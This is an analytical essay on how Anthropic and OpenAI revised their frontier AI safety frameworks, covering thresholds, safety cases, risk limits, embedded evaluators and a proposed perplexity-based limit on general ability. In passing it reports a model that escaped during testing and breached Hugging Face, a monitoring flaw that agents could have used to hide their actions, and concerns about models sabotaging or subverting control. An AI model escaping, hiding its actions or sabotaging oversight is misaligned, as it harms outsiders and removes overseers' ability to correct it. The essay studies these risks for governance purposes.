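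Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to check by giving them to an outside reviewer when it makes them, with dates and probabilities, and publishing them once the models are released. About seven in ten forecasts made with 70% confidence should come true. Competitors would learn little they could use, since they would see each forecast only after the release of the model it described. A useful record would take a year or two to build, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development, but readers would eventually learn whether the company tends to expect too much or too little.

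A false alarm would do little harm under the current policy, because better security and monitoring are useful even if research isn't accelerating. This threshold is therefore a good place to use forecasts. The choice would be harder if meeting the threshold required Anthropic to stop training, because the company would have a strong financial reason to forecast slower progress, and nobody outside could show that the forecast was too low until the models arrived.

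## How the companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research at least twice between March 2025 and July 2026. A company that rewrites a threshold may have learned that the old one was badly designed, or it may be loosening the threshold because its models are getting close to it. The announcement will probably look much the same either way, since the company will explain what was wrong with the old wording.

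### Three years of revisions

| Date | Company | Main change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First policy | To prepare for risks that didn't exist yet |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Trial framework | To track and guard against catastrophic risks |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework | To identify dangerous capabilities before they cause harm |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Arguments in place of prespecified tests, longer gaps between assessments, new threshold for AI research | Fixed tests could miss new risks, and frequent testing left too little time for better testing |
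| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels, an approach to deceptive models | Better understanding of the risks and safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for state weapons programmes, AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Criteria for listing a danger, persuasion removed | To concentrate on the most severe risks |
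| May 2025 | Anthropic | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Theft by insiders added little to the risks in question |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New level for harmful manipulation | Its own research on how models manipulate people |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0, a complete rewrite | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, and safeguards that one company can't provide alone |
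| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clearer statement that it can pause whenever it sees fit | Clarification |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Levels | To cover lesser but significant risks |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons reworded | To match the danger it had in mind more closely |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Further changes announced | The current framework was too narrow for its coming models |

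A single revision can tighten some rules and loosen others. In October 2024 Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research, but it also doubled the interval for counting improvements made after training, from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of testing well. That is believable, but with the eight-month safety margin in the earlier example, the longer interval cuts the time left for building safeguards from five months to two.

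Anthropic also dropped a rule that called for a sixfold buffer between its warning level and the real threshold, because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise figure. This reason is less convincing, since a company can choose a generous margin even if nobody knows how large it should be.

In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise would have been hard to keep, but it would have made Anthropic prepare early. OpenAI failed to prepare early with its Critical standard for cybersecurity.

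### Anthropic's version 3.0

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise also had an exception. Both work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, but the assessment gives only their own views.

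In 2023 Anthropic's exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have to press the American government to regulate.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
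|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the exception applies | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Escalating safety levels, with the higher ones largely undefined | Company plans, plus separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| Assessment of risk | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on all public models and on internal models that pose significant extra risk |
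| Protection of model weights against the strongest state attackers | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | One threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, another for dramatic acceleration | Dramatic acceleration only |

Anthropic's old policy required a fixed set of safeguards once a model reached a threshold. Anthropic now considers fixed lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It keeps its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. It also recommends much stricter standards for all developers, but doesn't promise to meet them if others don't.

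The new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and public policy. Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. In the Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

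### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic says it rewrote its framework partly because its thresholds hadn't made clear how risky its models were. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, it writes, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends.

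This ambiguity also undermined one purpose of the policy. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached one, it could still add safeguards to its own models, but that uncertainty was a weak argument for new laws.

The higher levels also looked too demanding for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

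Anthropic's most disputed reason for rewriting its policy is competition. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose influence over safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because the admission could force it to stop. This incentive was real, but removing the requirement to stop also makes the admission less important.

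In 2026, two companies slowed down without a standing promise to do so. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and said the pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents, according to TechCrunch's report on OpenAI's later proposal. These delays lasted weeks, but the old pledge could have required one with no fixed end, which would have been much harder for a single company to sustain.

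Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither covers a close race in which one rival's safeguards are weak or unknown. That is probably the most likely kind of race, and the one in which a company would find it hardest to pause voluntarily.

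### Did Anthropic weaken its commitments?

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release will attract less attention. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the old pledge was firmer than it was. Other developers may copy the weaker promises without publishing similar reports.

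They still came to view the document more favourably as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. No existing safeguard became weaker, and no other developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. Their main remaining worry is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

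However, being honest about a weaker promise doesn't restore the protection that the stronger one offered. Williams and Freund suggest some replacements that would have been easy to adopt, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have promised these without risking its position in the race.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the clearest case of a company changing a rule as a model approached it. In February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. If it had concluded that the model could, its old policy would have required it to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. That same month, Anthropic removed this threshold and kept only the higher one.

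A reasonable defence is that Version 3.0's separate threshold for sabotage describes the danger better than a comparison with junior staff does. Anthropic had explained in 2025 that the main danger at the lower threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. But its obligation is now weaker. At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic commits itself only to reporting on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. Making a strong argument that the models won't commit sabotage is now a recommendation, which Anthropic expects to meet but doesn't guarantee.

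Version 3.0 also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons and dropped the earlier promise to investigate hacking. Williams and Freund found no explanation for either change and guess that Anthropic had come to believe these sources were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within weeks, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

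On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite, a stronger term than OpenAI's own. Constantin also reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

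OpenAI then published its new practices in separate posts and kept using the old thresholds, including for its Critical ratings of Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wanted before training runs.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. It also assessed at every stage whether the protections suited the model's abilities and access. The reviews apply even to a model that isn't rated Critical or whose danger doesn't match any category, which addresses a gap that the July break-in exposed.

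However, OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. A company can also abandon a practice described in a post more easily than one in its framework, because California requires companies to publish and explain material changes to their frameworks.

### Safety cases

A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. Under a capability threshold, a developer can proceed with a model unless there is evidence of a listed danger. With a safety case, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, so a strange, unexplained result is a reason to wait. Columbia's managers would likewise have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

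According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved.

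A safety case is limited to the dangers people have thought of. Suppose the estimated chance of a serious accident in a safety case is one in 1,000. If one in 20 such arguments contains a major error, and the chance of an accident is 10% when it does, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%. That is six times the original estimate, and most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

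An independent reviewer can look for such errors, but the developer usually writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. Anthropic, which also prefers arguments to lists, concedes that one actor's idea of a good assessment "may be very different from another's".

### Limits on risk

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, discusses a more direct approach, in which a company or regulator would state how much risk is too much. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

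Such a limit applies however the harm is caused. For example, a limit on the risk of large economic damage would have applied to Mythos Preview even without a hacking threshold. The risk estimate would still omit a danger that nobody had imagined, but the limit wouldn't need rewriting once somebody noticed the danger.

The risk is hard to estimate. For a cyberattack, a company might multiply the number of likely attackers, the share who would use the model, the extra chance of success it gives them and the damage from each attack. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the result could be up to 81 times too high or too low. A company that wanted to release a model could choose favourable figures without saying anything false.

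For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to choose capability thresholds, then relying mostly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the limits. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what is "safe enough", and that governments, academics and civil society should take part. Involving outsiders would give the limits more legitimacy, but it wouldn't make the risk estimates more accurate.

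### Principles instead of detailed rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) compares two styles of regulation. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a particular test under a particular protocol. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle can cover a danger that nobody considered when writing it. OpenAI had no threshold that protected Hugging Face in July, but a principle against harming outsiders during a test would have applied.

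A principle leaves the developer much more discretion than a specific rule does. Readers of Anthropic's policy disagreed about what counted as a "public" deployment of Mythos Preview, even though that rule was fairly specific, and people could argue for much longer about the meaning of "safe".

Schuett and colleagues would start with principles and have regulators closely supervise how companies apply them. The regulators would build expertise and probably add more rules over time. AI companies have adopted the flexibility of principles with much less of the supervision. Anthropic replaced several detailed requirements with broader ones in 2024 and 2026, and its own executives remained the main judges of whether it met them.

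### Assessors inside the company

Outside testers usually see a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which testers can't study by questioning a finished model. Apollo wants outside testers to have the same access as employees.

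In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company made agreements with four organisations, hoping they would "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone would detect it |
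| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They have the right to publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement.

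An earlier trial suggests that the idea works. In July and August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent about three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, but the researchers hadn't checked. OpenAI could redact the researchers' public summary, and they weren't free to disclose what it removed.

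Critics think the new agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI hadn't given them employee-level access.

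The restrictions on conversations seem especially harmful for finding unanticipated dangers. An assessor with a fixed question can ask for the relevant data, but may need an engineer to mention something odd in casual conversation to discover that the question is wrong. In May 2026, one OpenAI team knew that agents were using a message board, and an assessor who could talk only to approved staff might never have met anyone from that team.

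### A shared limit on general ability

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, e^(−L) is the model's typical probability for the correct token, in the sense of a geometric mean.

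The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* give the company's figures:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
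| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major capabilities, expected but not yet seen |

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", because even a well-behaved system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. OpenAI would let the limits rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before crossing each agreed limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people could still monitor the model, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve.

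This is still an if-then rule, but it doesn't depend on a list of dangers. When a model's general ability reaches the limit, the developer must stop and make its case, even if nobody has predicted what the model might do. A shared limit would also answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

The measure has serious problems, and Pachocki acknowledges several of them. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a model could become much more dangerous after its initial training and stay within the limit. Developers also train on different data and test on different texts. The next window of capabilities that OpenAI expects is only 0.02 wide, so a small difference in measurement could put one company above it and another below. OpenAI calculated its figures on its private code, so outsiders can't check them.

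Pachocki's proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. The 30 November statement does make monitoring the first test, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Until other developers agree, OpenAI can keep training past any level it names.

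### How to tell learning from drift

The timing of a revision is weak evidence of whether a company loosened its framework. A better test is to apply the old and new wording to the same model. If the model was hard to clear under the old rule but passes the new one easily, the company should explain why the earlier doubt didn't matter. Anthropic's change to its AI research threshold looks like loosening on this test, although its new sabotage threshold partly addresses the concern. Its narrower reading of the threshold for new biological weapons also looks like loosening, though Anthropic was open about it.

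A company that has learned from a surprise should be able to show that its revised rules would have caught it. OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitors, and it could test its written rules in a similar way by checking who would have had to review the ExploitGym test and what evidence they would have needed to stop it. Anthropic had not announced a hacking threshold by the end of May 2026, so it had not yet turned the lesson of Mythos Preview into a rule of that kind.

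When a company replaces one promise with another, outsiders should ask whether they could tell if the company broke the new one. Anthropic's Risk Reports are fairly easy to check because they have a schedule, as are roadmap goals with dates. A promise to make a "strong argument" is hard to check unless someone independent judges the argument.

Revisions that make a company's work harder are better evidence of learning than ones that make it easier. OpenAI's new monitoring takes a lot of computing power, and cutting training off from the internet makes research harder. But a company could still adopt burdensome safeguards against its last accident while relaxing its rules on other dangers, so it makes sense to judge the changes as a whole.

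Companies could make this easier to judge by applying looser wording only to models they haven't started to assess. Anthropic had already begun assessing Mythos Preview when version 3.0 took effect, so under that rule it would have had to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.
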